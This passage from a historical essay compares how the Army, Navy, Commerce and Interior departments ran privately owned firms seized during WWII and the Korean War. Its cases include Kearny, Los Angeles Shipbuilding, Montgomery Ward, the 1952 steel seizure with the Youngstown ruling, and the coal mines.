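The Army then had difficulty stopping, partly because the lumber industry was short of woodworking machinery and depended on South Boston for spare parts. The War Production Board, the civilian agency that directed wartime industry, insisted that this part of the business continue. Murray was reluctant to run it without the more profitable shell contracts. So the War Department's orders for unneeded shells, which it kept up for the sake of labor policy, also kept lumber mills supplied with parts.

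The Ordnance Department stopped its orders after Germany surrendered, and Woods got its property back at the end of August 1945. Dodge sued in federal court, and the company eventually received $889,743.73. Dodge ran the company until his death in 1957.

The Labor Branch considered Woods a better test than Air Associates of how the government could run a plant despite hostile management. It also saw the case as proof that a private company could run a seized plant. But the Army never used the method again, perhaps partly because it was difficult to satisfy Murray, the union, the Ordnance Department and the lumber industry at the same time.

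### Admiral Bowen at Kearny

The Navy sent a more senior officer to its first seized plant, the Kearny, New Jersey, yard of the Federal Shipbuilding and Drydock Company, a subsidiary of U.S. Steel. About 16,000 workers had gone on strike there in August 1941 over maintenance of membership, not wages or hours. The National Defense Mediation Board, which preceded the War Labor Board, had recommended maintenance of membership. The union accepted the recommendation after twice rejecting it, but the company refused.

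The strike stopped work on about $450 million worth of ships. The company offered the yard to the government rather than accept the membership rule, but Roosevelt hesitated because the yard had been building ships ahead of schedule. After sixteen days he gave it to the Navy. TIME's *Navy Moves In* reported that, unlike at North American Aviation, the workers cheered and the management stepped aside. The workers expected the Navy to grant what the company had refused, and the managers offered the Navy their knowledge and experience.

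Rear Admiral Harold Bowen replaced Federal Shipbuilding's president, Lynn Korndorff. Bowen was an engineer who had headed the Navy's Bureau of Engineering and its research laboratory. According to Winkler's *The Construction of USS Atlanta and the Navy Seizure of Federal Shipbuilding*, he walked the yard from dawn to dusk, greatly improved safety, and earned the workers' trust.

Bowen was much less accommodating toward the workers' union. In his memoir, *Ships, Machinery and Mossback*, Bowen (1954) recalled having friendly relations with labor but refusing to recognize any union's right to bargain for the yard's workers. He also did not put maintenance of membership into effect. When the Mediation Board investigated, he replied that he would act only on instructions from the president or the Secretary of the Navy. The union had welcomed the seizure mainly because of this rule, but the rule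 was still not in effect when the Navy left.

The difference between the services only partly explains the contrast with Woods. In 1941 the Mediation Board could only make recommendations, while in August 1942 Roosevelt used the seizure order itself to direct the Army to carry out the purposes of a War Labor Board decision. Still, Bowen went further than the Army's hands-off policy at Air Associates, where the War Department had insisted that the company meet the union.

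During its 134 days in charge of Federal Shipbuilding, the Navy laid the keels of twelve ships, launched ten and put seven into commission. The yard appears to have worked well in that time, though the company had already done much of the work on any ship close to completion in August. The company was a capable builder before the seizure, and the yard also did well after the Navy returned it in January 1942. In May, with Korndorff back as president, it launched four destroyers within 50 minutes, and in 1943 it was reporting company records for building speed. Bowen kept the yard going and probably made it safer, but there is little evidence that he made it more productive.

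Pearl Harbor made it easier for the Navy to leave, because the union had committed itself to raising production for the war. The two sides still disagreed over union membership, and the company gave in only in May 1942, after the War Labor Board ordered it to. Korndorff said the company was complying because of the war emergency.

### Brewster and Los Angeles Shipbuilding

In the spring of 1942 the Navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster Aeronautical because its output was unsatisfactory. Brewster had plants in New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It made parts for dive bombers and was supposed to be building complete aircraft at a large new assembly plant. TIME counted it as the fifth firm the government had seized since the war began in Europe, and noted that the other four seizures had involved labor disputes.

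Roosevelt ordered the Navy to return the plants on May 20. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Under Private Operation* (1942), a wire report printed in New Zealand, he found that they would now be privately operated in a way that suited the war effort. His finding was about the company's future conduct, so it is not evidence that the Navy had raised output. The Brewster case shows that the Navy would act against a poor supplier, but not that it could improve one.

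The Navy took other firms for similar reasons. In *Executive Order 9351*, Roosevelt gave it the Howarth Pivoted Bearings Company in Philadelphia so that the plant could be "effectively operated" to make war materials. The clearest evidence comes from the Los Angeles Shipbuilding and Drydock Corporation, where the Navy had about $64 million in equipment and construction contracts.

In September 1943 a naval board of investigation examined the yard. It found that the yard had a system for billing the Navy but no real system for tracking costs, and that it lacked modern production lines. Between $5 million and $7 million was unaccounted for on one repair ship, the *Ajax*. The board blamed inefficient management and a poorly organized union, not fraud. The Navy tried to get the managers to correct these problems, but the talks failed. Roosevelt authorized the seizure in December, and Bowen, who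 had become a Navy troubleshooter for industrial problems, found the yard in even worse condition than the board had thought.

Navy officers ran the yard only briefly before the Navy handed its management to Todd Shipyards, which already ran several other yards. Todd managed the yard until the end of the war and then bought the property. Under Todd, the yard reportedly converted 2,376 ships in the war's final years. Bowen calculated that the seizure saved the government more than $13 million.

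Bowen's strongest comparison is between two ships of the same design. The *Ajax* cost $24.8 million in Los Angeles and took nearly a year longer to build than the *Vulcan*, which cost $12.8 million in Camden, New Jersey. This shows how badly the Los Angeles yard had performed but not how much it improved, because the *Ajax* was already under construction when the naval board met, months before Todd took over. The $13 million is also Bowen's own estimate of the results of a seizure in which he took part. Even so, the yard probably did improve, given its new management from an experienced shipbuilder, the end of some obvious waste and the large volume of later work.

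### The machine shops and the refineries

The Navy's later seizures covered many plants at once, and individual officers had less chance to reshape them. In August 1944, *Executive Order 9463* (Roosevelt, 1944) gave the Navy five machine shops in the San Francisco area, where a union was opposing overtime. A week later, *Executive Order 9466* (Roosevelt, 1944) added another group of shops. The Navy took one more under *Executive Order 9542* (Truman Library).

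The first of these orders tied the Navy's departure to restoring the shops to their efficiency before the interruption. The Navy therefore had to recover lost production but did not have to improve the shops beyond that level. It stayed for thirteen months, into September 1945, which suggests that the seizure ended more because the war was over than because production had recovered quickly. There are no output figures to show how much production the Navy recovered or whether it improved on the companies' methods.

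The refineries were a much larger undertaking. In a statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1945), Truman said that strikes had shut about fifty refineries, with roughly a third of the country's refining capacity, and some related transport. He argued that the shortage was already endangering military operations. On October 4, 1945, he ordered the Navy to take over the plants of 26 companies and several pipelines.

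The workers wanted a 30 percent raise to make up for the earnings they lost when the long wartime workweek ended. People's World, a left-wing news site, reports that their union had accepted a compromise from Truman's labor secretary, but ten of eleven companies rejected it. The union called off the strike as soon as the Navy moved in. But the Navy had to keep the old terms of employment, so the workers went back without a raise, and the union felt that Truman had betrayed it.

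The seizure restored fuel production but did not settle the dispute. At Truman's request, Ben Moreell, the naval engineer who had organized the Navy's wartime construction battalions, helped negotiate a settlement, taking a more active part in bargaining than Army procedure would normally have allowed. The companies settled slowly. In mid-December the Navy announced that Sinclair had settled and would get its eleven plants back. The Gisborne Herald's *Strike Settled* (1945) reported that the agreement gave the workers less than the raise they had sought and included an anti-strike clause. The Navy still held 38 plants belonging to other companies.

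Two of the properties on the Navy's list had come under a civilian operator four months earlier. *Executive Order 9564* (Truman, 1945) authorized the Petroleum Administrator, who headed the wartime agency for oil, to take over Humble Oil's facilities at Ingleside, Texas. *Executive Order 9565* (Truman, 1945) did the same for Pure Oil's field at Cabin Creek, West Virginia. These cases offer little basis for comparing a civilian specialist with a military buyer, because the June orders dealt with separate local disputes, while the October strike reached across the industry and would probably have affected both places whoever had run them in June.

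The change is more useful as evidence of how Truman chose an operator. The Petroleum Administrator presumably knew the oil business better than the Navy, but the Navy needed fuel, and Truman based his public case on the armed forces' needs. A temporary wartime agency may also have looked like a poor choice for such a large job once the war was over.

### What naval expertise was good for

The Navy had a great deal of industrial experience. *Civilian Personnel*, a chapter in a history of the wartime Navy Department, says that by the end of the war the Navy was the world's largest employer of industrial labor. It had nearly 753,000 people on its payroll in June 1945, most of them in production work at places such as navy yards, ordnance plants and aviation establishments. An admiral taking over a private shipyard could draw on the Navy's own shipbuilders and repair workers.

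The Army also knew something about factories. It employed civilians in government-owned and government-operated plants, its Ordnance Department knew how to buy shells, and wartime recruitment brought in men like Gow. But at Air Associates it sent a procurement official and relied mainly on finding new private managers, whereas the Navy sent an engineer to Kearny who could take the president's place himself.

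This advantage helped most in finding out what was wrong. At Los Angeles, naval investigators could recognize poor production methods, examine the accounts and compare the yard with one that built the same kind of ship. But the Navy turned to Todd to run the yard day to day, just as the Army had turned to Murray. Both services had to bring in outside managers when they could not rely on a firm's own executives for a long period. The Navy's experience with ships gave it no obvious advantage in refining oil, and it ran the refineries largely through their existing managers.

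Todd suited its task better than Murray did. It already ran shipyards, and it wanted the Los Angeles yard enough to buy it after the war. Murray came from a different branch of manufacturing and had little interest in woodworking machinery unless shell orders made the arrangement profitable. The comparison is imperfect, because Todd took over a yard whose main problem was bad management, while Murray entered a working plant in the middle of a fight over union rights. It still suggests that a service choosing an outside operator had to look closely at the operator's experience and motives.

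Roosevelt did not assume that either service understood labor relations. *Executive Order 8868* (Roosevelt, 1941) required the Navy to employ "a competent civilian adviser on industrial relations" at Kearny, and his order for Woods gave the Army the same instruction. The Army later developed detailed procedures and a specialist labor staff. Bowen's conduct at Kearny suggests that engineering skill could not replace them, although the Navy seized Kearny before most of the cases from which the Army learned.

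Neither service has a strong record of improving badly run firms. The Army's change of managers at Air Associates did not last, and the Navy held Brewster too briefly to provide much evidence. The Los Angeles yard is the best example of improvement. Its seizure order, *Executive Order 9400*, required the Navy to stay until the president determined that private owners would run the yard efficiently. This was a more demanding condition than at plants seized over strikes, where the government usually needed only to restore the interrupted production before leaving.

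## What happened when the Commerce Department held Montgomery Ward and the steel mills?

The mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward allows a closer comparison between a civilian and a military operator than the two oil properties that passed from the Petroleum Administrator to the Navy. The Commerce Department held the company's Chicago properties for two weeks in the spring of 1944. The Army took them that December, along with properties in other cities, and kept them for almost ten months. Both agencies dealt with the same chairman, Sewell Avery, and much the same dispute. In 1952 Commerce seized most of the country's steel mills, a far larger undertaking, but lost control of them after a Supreme Court ruling. The steel seizure is much better evidence of whether choosing a civilian operator could make a seizure lawful than of how well a civilian department could run a business, because the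 companies' own presidents ran the mills.

### Avery's refusal

Montgomery Ward was second only to Sears in mail-order sales, with 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes Avery as a domineering executive who detested organized labor and Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1942 he told the War Labor Board that he would accept its terms for the union at his Chicago warehouse only if the president personally ordered him to. Roosevelt gave the order, and Avery complied under protest.

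A year later he refused to renew the contract because, he said, the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board ordered him to extend it until the workers could vote on the question. He rejected that order too, and the workers went on strike on April 12, 1944.

Montgomery Ward's lawyers had a serious argument that the War Labor Disputes Act did not cover the company. The Act let the president seize a plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war, and Montgomery Ward mostly sold things that other firms had made. But the company had promoted itself as essential to the war effort and had obtained tens of thousands of government ratings that gave it special access to scarce materials.

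Attorney General Francis Biddle used those ratings against the company in a legal opinion for Roosevelt dated April 22. He pointed out that one division made aircraft parts and that farmers depended on the company for supplies, and he warned that the strike could spread. He concluded that the Act covered the seizure, though he did not analyze its wording closely. He also made the much broader argument that the president's constitutional powers in wartime, taken together, allowed reasonable steps to prevent labor disturbances that seriously threatened the war, and that a modern war required a stable civilian economy. Under this argument, Roosevelt could seize a retailer without authorization from Congress.

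### Two weeks under the Commerce Department

Roosevelt signed the order on April 25. It let the Secretary of Commerce operate the Chicago properties "in any manner that he deems necessary for the successful prosecution of the war."

The government still wanted soldiers to help, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected. According to Biddle's 1962 memoir, which Waxman and Weitzman quote, Stimson told Roosevelt that the Army needed every man and must not "act as clerks to sell women's panties over the counter." Biddle was writing eighteen years later, so the wording may not be exact, but the complaint fits the War Department's general opposition to taking over firms that made nothing it needed.

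Under Secretary of Commerce Wayne Chatfield Taylor went to Avery's office early on April 26 with a Justice Department lawyer. A U.S. marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers joined them later. Avery would not compromise. The next morning he walked in on a meeting between Taylor and Biddle in his office, sat down and refused to move. Biddle ordered the soldiers to remove him. Two of them carried Avery, who was almost seventy, out of the building with his arms crossed. He called Biddle a "New Dealer" on the way. An Associated Press photograph of the scene ran on front pages across the country.

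The best-known picture of soldiers at a seized firm therefore comes from a seizure that a civilian department was running, and a civilian official gave the soldiers their order. The military was in public view within two days, despite the choice of Commerce.

After Avery was removed from his office, he could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. During one of the two seizures, TIME reported that the Chicago plant seemed to be working normally, with typists filling out orders and all but the top executives at their desks. Federal agents patrolled the building and arrested a junior executive who tore down a poster forbidding dismissals without government approval, but it was harder to stop executives from taking Avery's instructions by telephone.

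In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans called the April seizure a mistake. Waxman and Weitzman think most people saw Avery as a victim of government overreach. The poll covers only that seizure, so it does not show whether people would have minded an Army takeover more or less. The photograph also makes the result harder to interpret, since some respondents may have been objecting to the soldiers and others to the seizure itself.

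The House set up a select committee to investigate, and a special Senate subcommittee later issued a scathing report. Some members of Congress were angrier about Biddle's broad view of presidential power than about anything Commerce had done. One Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler."

The National Labor Relations Board held the union election in Chicago, and the union won. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* recounts that the government then "hastily withdrew," less than two weeks after Avery's removal. Waxman and Weitzman put more weight on the seizure's unpopularity in an election year. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, because the vote gave the government a respectable reason to end a seizure it no longer wanted.

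Commerce kept control long enough for the workers to choose their representative, which was the immediate point in dispute. It did not obtain a contract for them, and after the government left, Avery refused to extend the old one. The early departure also left the legal question open. The government had asked a federal court for an injunction, but the judge dismissed the case because the company had its property back.

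### The Army's ten months

Talks on a new contract broke down over maintenance of membership and several other clauses that Avery had accepted only under protest in the old contract. One was a voluntary checkoff, under which the company would deduct union dues from the pay of workers who agreed to it. At other Montgomery Ward properties, the unions were also fighting over back pay, holiday pay and overtime. By late December, workers at four stores in the Detroit area were on strike. In a statement posted by The American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join them. He noted that the War Labor Board's findings had been unanimous, so even its employer members had sided against Avery.

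Officials overrode the War Department's renewed objections by citing Commerce's failure as proof that no other department could handle the company. This reasoning was weak because Commerce had held only one firm's Chicago properties for two weeks, which could not show how every civilian department would perform with more time. The Interior Department had also already held coal mines. The spring seizure did show that Avery would resist anyone who did not interfere with his managers or his telephone.

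On December 28 the Army began taking over properties in nine places, from Jamaica, New York, to Portland, Oregon. The managers did not help, as the Army had expected. It impounded the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. It also seized several properties that had no part in the dispute, because the others needed them to operate. It kept many of the company's other supervisors but had to check constantly that they were following its rules.

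The Army did not simply give the unions what they wanted. Montgomery Ward had banned union activity on its premises and would not let unions use bulletin boards. The union thought this illegal, so the Army asked the National Labor Relations Board for a ruling and put it into effect at once. When the unions wanted to see individual wage rates, the Army consulted three agencies:

- The National Labor Relations Board replied that labor law did not require the company to hand over the figures.
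- The Justice Department advised that doing so would not change the terms of employment, which the War Labor Disputes Act had frozen.
- The War Labor Board called it good industrial relations practice.

The Army then gave the unions the figures. It had the power to act but relied on civilian agencies to tell it what labor law and good practice required.

The courts slowed the Army down much more than these consultations did. On the day the Army moved in, the government sued for a declaration that its possession was lawful. While the case was pending, the Army did very little about maintenance of membership or the unions' other basic demands, for fear of damaging the government's position.

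The government lost *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* on January 27, 1945. Sullivan (1945) accepted that the War Labor Disputes Act was constitutional but held that it did not cover a retail distribution business. He looked for a dictionary that defined "production" to include distribution and found none. Montgomery Ward owned three factories, but they were a minor part of its business, and Roosevelt's order did not include them.

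Sullivan also rejected Biddle's broader argument. He thought a president could take supplies, or even a particular railroad, when the military need was immediate. But the Chicago offices were far from any fighting, and as far as he knew the armed forces had what they needed. In his view, a labor dispute that might someday interrupt deliveries did not justify a seizure. He wrote that only Congress could compel the parties to follow the War Labor Board's recommendations if they refused.

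The Army stayed while the government appealed, but it could not make progress toward a labor agreement, and the workers grew bitter about the delay. In June a divided appeals court reversed Sullivan's ruling. The majority held that "production" in the Act covered handling and transporting goods. It cited earlier Supreme Court decisions favorable to emergency powers but did not need to decide whether Roosevelt could have acted without a statute.

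The Army could now enforce the War Labor Board's orders, but uncertainty over the status of the company's revenues made this almost as hard as before. When the war ended, the War Department wanted to leave immediately. The Labor Department and the Attorney General objected, and the Army stayed for two more months, until October 18, 1945. By then it had put most of the unions' demands into effect. In November the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed because the seizure had ended.

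### Why the Army got further

The Army clearly achieved more than Commerce. It took real control from Avery's managers and eventually gave the workers most of the terms the War Labor Board had ordered. It is much less clear that the Army succeeded because it was a military agency.

Civilian officials could have taken any of the Army's tougher measures, including impounding records and dismissing store managers. A civilian ordered Avery's removal in April, and Commerce also had soldiers available. The Army did not obviously have more legal authority over each property, because Roosevelt's April order already let the Secretary of Commerce do whatever he thought necessary. The Army's orders were broader mainly in the number of places they covered. This mattered because the company's stores depended on central offices and on each other, and managers outside the seizure could work around it.

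The Army probably achieved more than Commerce mainly because it held Montgomery Ward longer. If it had left after two weeks, it would have had little to show beyond some dismissals and a lawsuit. Much of what it achieved came after the appeals court's ruling in June, more than five months into the seizure. The Army could also learn from Commerce's experience, which had shown that Avery would not cooperate and that removing him from the building was not enough. And by December Roosevelt had won reelection, so the White House had less reason to fear a bad poll.

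The Army's greatest organizational advantage was its staff. It could send officers to nine places at once, and its labor office had dealt with a defiant employer at S. A. Woods for more than two years. The Commerce Department had run no seized firm before April 1944. A civilian department with the same experience and a comparable field staff might have done as well, but it is hard to name one from that year that had both and also knew retailing.

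A third government operation at Montgomery Ward supports the idea that the kind of business mattered. On May 21, 1944, shortly after Commerce left Chicago, the government took over the company's Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois, and the War Department ran it. Hummer normally made farm equipment, but part of the plant was then making carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft, so the Army had a procurement interest there that it didn't have in the stores. Roosevelt apparently found it easy to give the Army the part of Montgomery Ward that made weapons parts, but he turned to it for the rest only after trying Commerce.

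The comparison supports only limited conclusions. The Army and Commerce faced the same opponent, but Commerce held properties in one city until a vote, while the Army enforced a set of Board orders in several states. No sales or delivery figures show which agency was better at keeping the business going.

### Commerce takes the steel mills

The steel dispute began when the steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951, during the Korean War. Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, which helped administer the wartime limits on pay, and the union postponed its strike four times. In March 1952 the Board recommended a pay increase that Korman, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, puts at 26 cents an hour. The union accepted, but the companies refused unless the government let them raise the price of steel by $12 a ton, which Truman feared would wreck his price controls.

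The union called its strike for one minute past midnight on April 9. Truman could have sought a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to stop the strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the workers had already stayed on the job more than 80 days without a contract. At 10:30 p.m. on April 8, he announced on television and radio that Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer would take over 88 mills.

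Truman's choice of Commerce is puzzling, because his justification for the seizure was mostly military. His order, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), refers to American troops in combat, the weapons they needed and the atomic energy program. That reasoning made the Defense Department the obvious operator. Truman didn't explain his choice in the order, and Kayle (2003), a lawyer on his White House staff, doesn't explain it in *A View from the Inside*.

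Several circumstances may explain why Truman chose Commerce over Defense. Only a small share of U.S. Steel's output went directly into military or atomic energy orders, according to an affidavit by Lewis Parsons, a company vice president, so Defense lacked the kind of contract claim that the Army had at an aircraft plant. The dispute was about wages and prices, which civilian agencies controlled. Truman also was not using the Selective Service Act of 1948, whose provisions on unfilled defense orders would have made the military a more natural choice. These are inferences, and cabinet politics may have mattered more.

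Sawyer's operation of the steel mills is much better documented. Just before midnight he telegraphed the companies, appointing their presidents as operating managers for the United States. Truman's order required the managements to carry on as usual unless Sawyer directed otherwise, and it allowed the companies to keep paying dividends. At first the only visible changes were to be a U.S. flag over each mill and a separate set of books for the period of the seizure. The union called off the strike.

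The steel company presidents served as operating managers while denying that the government had any right to appoint them. The court record contains affidavits by Parsons and others, along with a company exhibit, *Chronology of Labor Dispute Between the United States Steel Company* (1952). These documents include the reply of U.S. Steel's president, Benjamin Fairless, who agreed under protest to act as operating manager, told Sawyer that the seizure was unconstitutional, and promised to go to court.

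On April 11 Sawyer set up a small steel organization inside his department. A comptroller was to collect financial reports, and a production division was to review how much steel the mills made and what kinds. A compliance division would check that the companies obeyed Sawyer, and a lawyer and a liaison officer would help him deal with them. Existing Commerce staff were to do the rest of the work. The organization was meant to supervise steel executives and would have been little use if they had walked out.

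Parsons complained that Sawyer had no experience of managing steel mills and could now overrule people who did. Sawyer formally had that power, but he left production to them. Howard Westwood (1977), one of the companies' lawyers, wrote in a review of Maeva Marcus's history of the case that the seizure in itself was "but a matter of bookkeeping." Commerce had an easier time with the steel presidents than with Avery, mainly because the presidents chose to fight in court and keep the furnaces running. The case provides almost no evidence of whether Commerce could have made steel without them.

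### Sawyer's plans for wages

Sawyer's power over wages was the part of the seizure that could hurt the companies. Truman ordered him to set the terms of employment, which was more than the War Labor Disputes Act had let an operating agency do on its own.

He was slow to use it. On April 12 he said he would not consider any changes until a White House aide, John Steelman, had finished trying to settle the dispute. When those talks failed on April 15, he promised to proceed "promptly but not precipitately." Three days later he met each side separately and proposed one last joint meeting, hoping to get the government "out of the steel business." The companies first wanted to know what price increase they could expect, and he could not get them an answer that day.

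On April 20 Sawyer said on the television program *Meet the Press* that there would "certainly be some wage increases granted," but he gave no amount or date. In a letter three days later, he asked Roger Putnam, head of the Economic Stabilization Agency, to draft the changes for Truman's approval. Commerce thus depended on another civilian agency for its steel wage policy, much as the Army had at Montgomery Ward.

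Korman writes that Truman hoped the threat of a government-imposed raise would push the companies into a quick settlement. Kayle recalls that the president later told both sides that Sawyer was about to make changes neither of them would like. The companies had reason to fear even a temporary raise because, as Westwood explains, the union would have bargained from the higher wage from then on. Their lawyers therefore cared more, in the short run, about stopping Sawyer's raise than about getting the mills back.

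On April 9, District Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused to block the seizure, partly because possession alone was doing the companies no immediate harm. Sawyer then promised a raise, which gave the companies a more concrete injury to claim. When they came before another judge, David Pine, on April 24, they could argue that Sawyer was about to spend their money.

Pine surprised the lawyers on both sides by going straight to the constitutional question. The government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told him that the courts had no power to restrain the president and that the only checks were elections and impeachment. Pine ruled against the government on April 29, and the steelworkers immediately went on strike. The appeals court suspended his order by five votes to four, which left Sawyer free for the moment to raise wages. The union went back to work at Truman's request.

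On May 3, union and company leaders came close to a settlement at the White House. Then they learned that the Supreme Court would hear the case and that Sawyer could not change wages in the meantime. The companies no longer had any reason to make concessions, and the talks collapsed. Kayle, who wanted to rescue Truman's reputation, may have been too sure that the dispute would otherwise have ended that day, but Korman also describes an agreement in principle. Without the power to change wages, Sawyer held the mills but had very little influence over the people in them. Litigation had left the Army in much the same position at Montgomery Ward for the first half of 1945.

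### What the Supreme Court decided

On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to take the mills had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and the government did not claim that one did. Two existing laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but it admitted that it had not met them, and it had called the procedure in one of the laws too cumbersome for the crisis.

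Black then rejected each constitutional source. Being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." His duty to see that the laws were faithfully executed did not authorize the seizure either, because the steel order carried out his own policy, not one Congress had made. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without a statute, Black wrote, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws.

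Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became more influential than the majority opinion. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the result may depend on events. He has the least power when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways of handling such disputes. In 1947 the House had voted down a seizure amendment by more than three to one.

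Jackson also examined the government's argument that because Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could seize the means of supplying them. This alarmed Jackson because a president could then increase his power at home by sending soldiers abroad, where the courts and Congress had less control over him. The Constitution made Congress responsible for raising and supporting the armed forces, and even in wartime the military could house soldiers in private homes only as the law allowed. Jackson would give a president great freedom to use force against the outside world, but not in a lawful economic struggle between companies and workers at home. The president held both civilian and military office, he wrote, so that "the civilian would control the military."

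Justice William O. Douglas acknowledged that a president with the armed services at his disposal could act faster and more forcefully than Congress, but said this did not settle who had the right to act. American history and tradition, he wrote, "rebel at the thought" that military power carries authority over civilian affairs with it. He also argued that only Congress could authorize the taking of a plant or approve it afterward, because a taking of even a week obliged the government to compensate the owner, and only Congress could raise the money.

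The decision was less sweeping than the vote suggests. According to an essay from the Independent Institute, a think tank hostile to government seizures, only Black and Douglas flatly denied that a president could ever seize an industry without authorization from Congress. The other justices in the majority left at least some room for a seizure when Congress had been silent. After the ruling, Truman told Sawyer to give up the mills at once, and the union began a strike that lasted 53 days.

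### Why a civilian operator did not help

Jackson and Douglas objected to the source of Truman's power. There were no soldiers in the mills. Sawyer, a civilian secretary, held them, and the companies' own presidents ran them. But Truman had signed the order partly as commander in chief, and his lawyers defended it partly on that basis. Sawyer could receive from Truman only the authority that Truman had, so if Truman had none, it made no difference whether he gave the mills to the Commerce Department or the Defense Department.

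The government reused much of its Montgomery Ward brief in the steel case, and Waxman and Weitzman found that it copied most of the section on presidential power almost word for word. Westwood considered this a mistake because the earlier argument concerned a war that Congress had declared, and Congress never declared war in Korea. A bigger difference was that in 1945 the government could also rely on the War Labor Disputes Act. The appeals court read the Act generously and upheld the Army's seizure of the retailer on that ground alone. The Act had expired by 1952, and the courts would not let Commerce hold the steel mills without a statute, even though steel was vital to the war.

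The justices disagreed about what the Montgomery Ward episode meant. Frankfurter treated Biddle's opinion as resting on the Act. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had advised Biddle on the seizures in 1944 and wrote for the three dissenters, quoted the opinion in support of broad presidential power. The text supported both readings, since Biddle had argued that either ground was enough. But Vinson was not a detached reader, because, according to Korman, Truman had privately asked him about the steel seizure beforehand and Vinson had told him the courts would probably uphold it.

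A civilian operator did not win over the public either. According to Korman, almost every major newspaper attacked the steel seizure, and many compared Truman to a dictator. Clarence Randall, the head of Inland Steel, likened him to Caesar, Mussolini and Hitler. The reaction was not entirely spontaneous, since the steel companies paid for a publicity campaign that encouraged it. But as in April 1944, when Commerce took charge of Montgomery Ward, critics concentrated on the president's claim to power and showed little interest in which department had received the firm.

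The choice of department could still matter legally. A president relying on a statute that named the operating agency would have to use that agency. Jackson pointed out that Congress had forbidden presidents to use the Army to execute the general laws without express authorization. If Truman had sent soldiers to run the mills, he might have given the companies a second argument against the seizure. He avoided that argument by choosing Commerce, but he still needed a law that allowed him to take the mills.

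## How did the Interior Department run the coal mines?

The coal seizures are the best evidence of how a civilian agency could run an industry it already knew. Interior's Bureau of Mines was the federal authority on mine safety, and since 1941 its inspectors could enter a mine without the owner's consent. The department had also taken over the regulation of soft-coal prices from a commission that Roosevelt abolished. Around 1940, TIME reported, its officials had spent nearly a year writing prices and codes. During the war its secretary, Harold Ickes, was also Petroleum Administrator and Solid Fuels Coordinator. The trade magazine Coal Age (2012) wrote that these posts made him perhaps the most influential man in the administration after Roosevelt.

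### Why the Army did not get the mines

Roosevelt had considered using the Army in November 1941, during a dispute at coal mines owned by steel companies. He consulted Secretary of War Stimson, and officials prepared a plan for the Army to take over the mines if necessary, according to a wire report in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

A much larger dispute followed in the spring of 1943. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, wanted a raise above the government's wage ceiling and refused to take the case to the War Labor Board. By the end of April more than 73,000 soft-coal miners were on strike. Roosevelt called the stoppages "strikes against the United States Government itself," as New Zealand's Otago Daily Times reported in *American Strikers* (1943). Another New Zealand paper, the Evening Post, reported in *Not Stopped* (1943) that many congressmen and newspapers were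 urging him to use force. On May 1 Roosevelt put Ickes in charge of the struck mines.

The Army could guard the mines but had few soldiers who could work in them. During a later strike, William Green, head of the American Federation of Labor, said that neither troops with bayonets nor court injunctions could "produce one single ton of coal" (Wieck 1947, *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*). Central and western Pennsylvania alone had 125,000 miners, so the Army would have had to train a very large force for skilled and dangerous work. Roosevelt also had a political reason for caution, since he needed labor's votes (*Coal Age*).

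In June 1943 he announced that he would ask Congress for the power to induct people who stopped work at plants and mines the government was operating, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *U.S. Coal Miners* (1943). Induction would have given the government legal authority over strikers, but it would still have needed them to dig, and punishing them would have reduced coal production.

The strikes also changed the War Department's view of labor law. In May 1943 its leaders opposed heavy criminal penalties for strikers because these might upset the unions' no-strike pledge. By mid-June, as *The Army and Industrial Manpower* recounts, Stimson and the Secretary of the Navy were backing the bill that became the War Labor Disputes Act and cited the coal strike as a main reason.

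### The first seizures

Preis, a Trotskyist labor historian who thought the seizure was a sham, writes that Ickes took possession in May 1943 by ordering the American flag flown over the mines. The regulations partly support his view, since they left company officers running the mines. According to Willcox and Landis, these officers could not commit the United States to anything without specific instructions. A miner who had no workers' compensation cover and was hurt through negligence could still sue the company.

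This arrangement left the managers in place, but the miners struck again in June. When the union called them back, only 20,000 of the 125,000 in central and western Pennsylvania returned at first. Many voted to stay out until they had a contract with a raise. TIME reported that by autumn Ickes had handed back the last of the mines and was pressing the War Labor Board to approve a new contract, while local strikes were already breaking out.

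Roosevelt seized the mines again on November 1. In his *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines* (1943), he said he understood that the miners wanted to work under a contract, and he authorized Ickes to sign one with their representatives for the period of government operation. Many miners still refused to work at first, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), and the War Labor Board eventually allowed a raise of $1.50 a day. Coal strikes led to the loss of more than nine million days of work that year. Because miners followed a rule of "no contract, no work," Interior's knowledge of the industry had not been enough to end the strikes.

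### The Krug-Lewis agreement

The union had little reason to fear another seizure in 1946. The earlier seizures had brought it generous contracts with the government, according to *Government and Labor*, Brinley's 1967 history thesis on the dispute.

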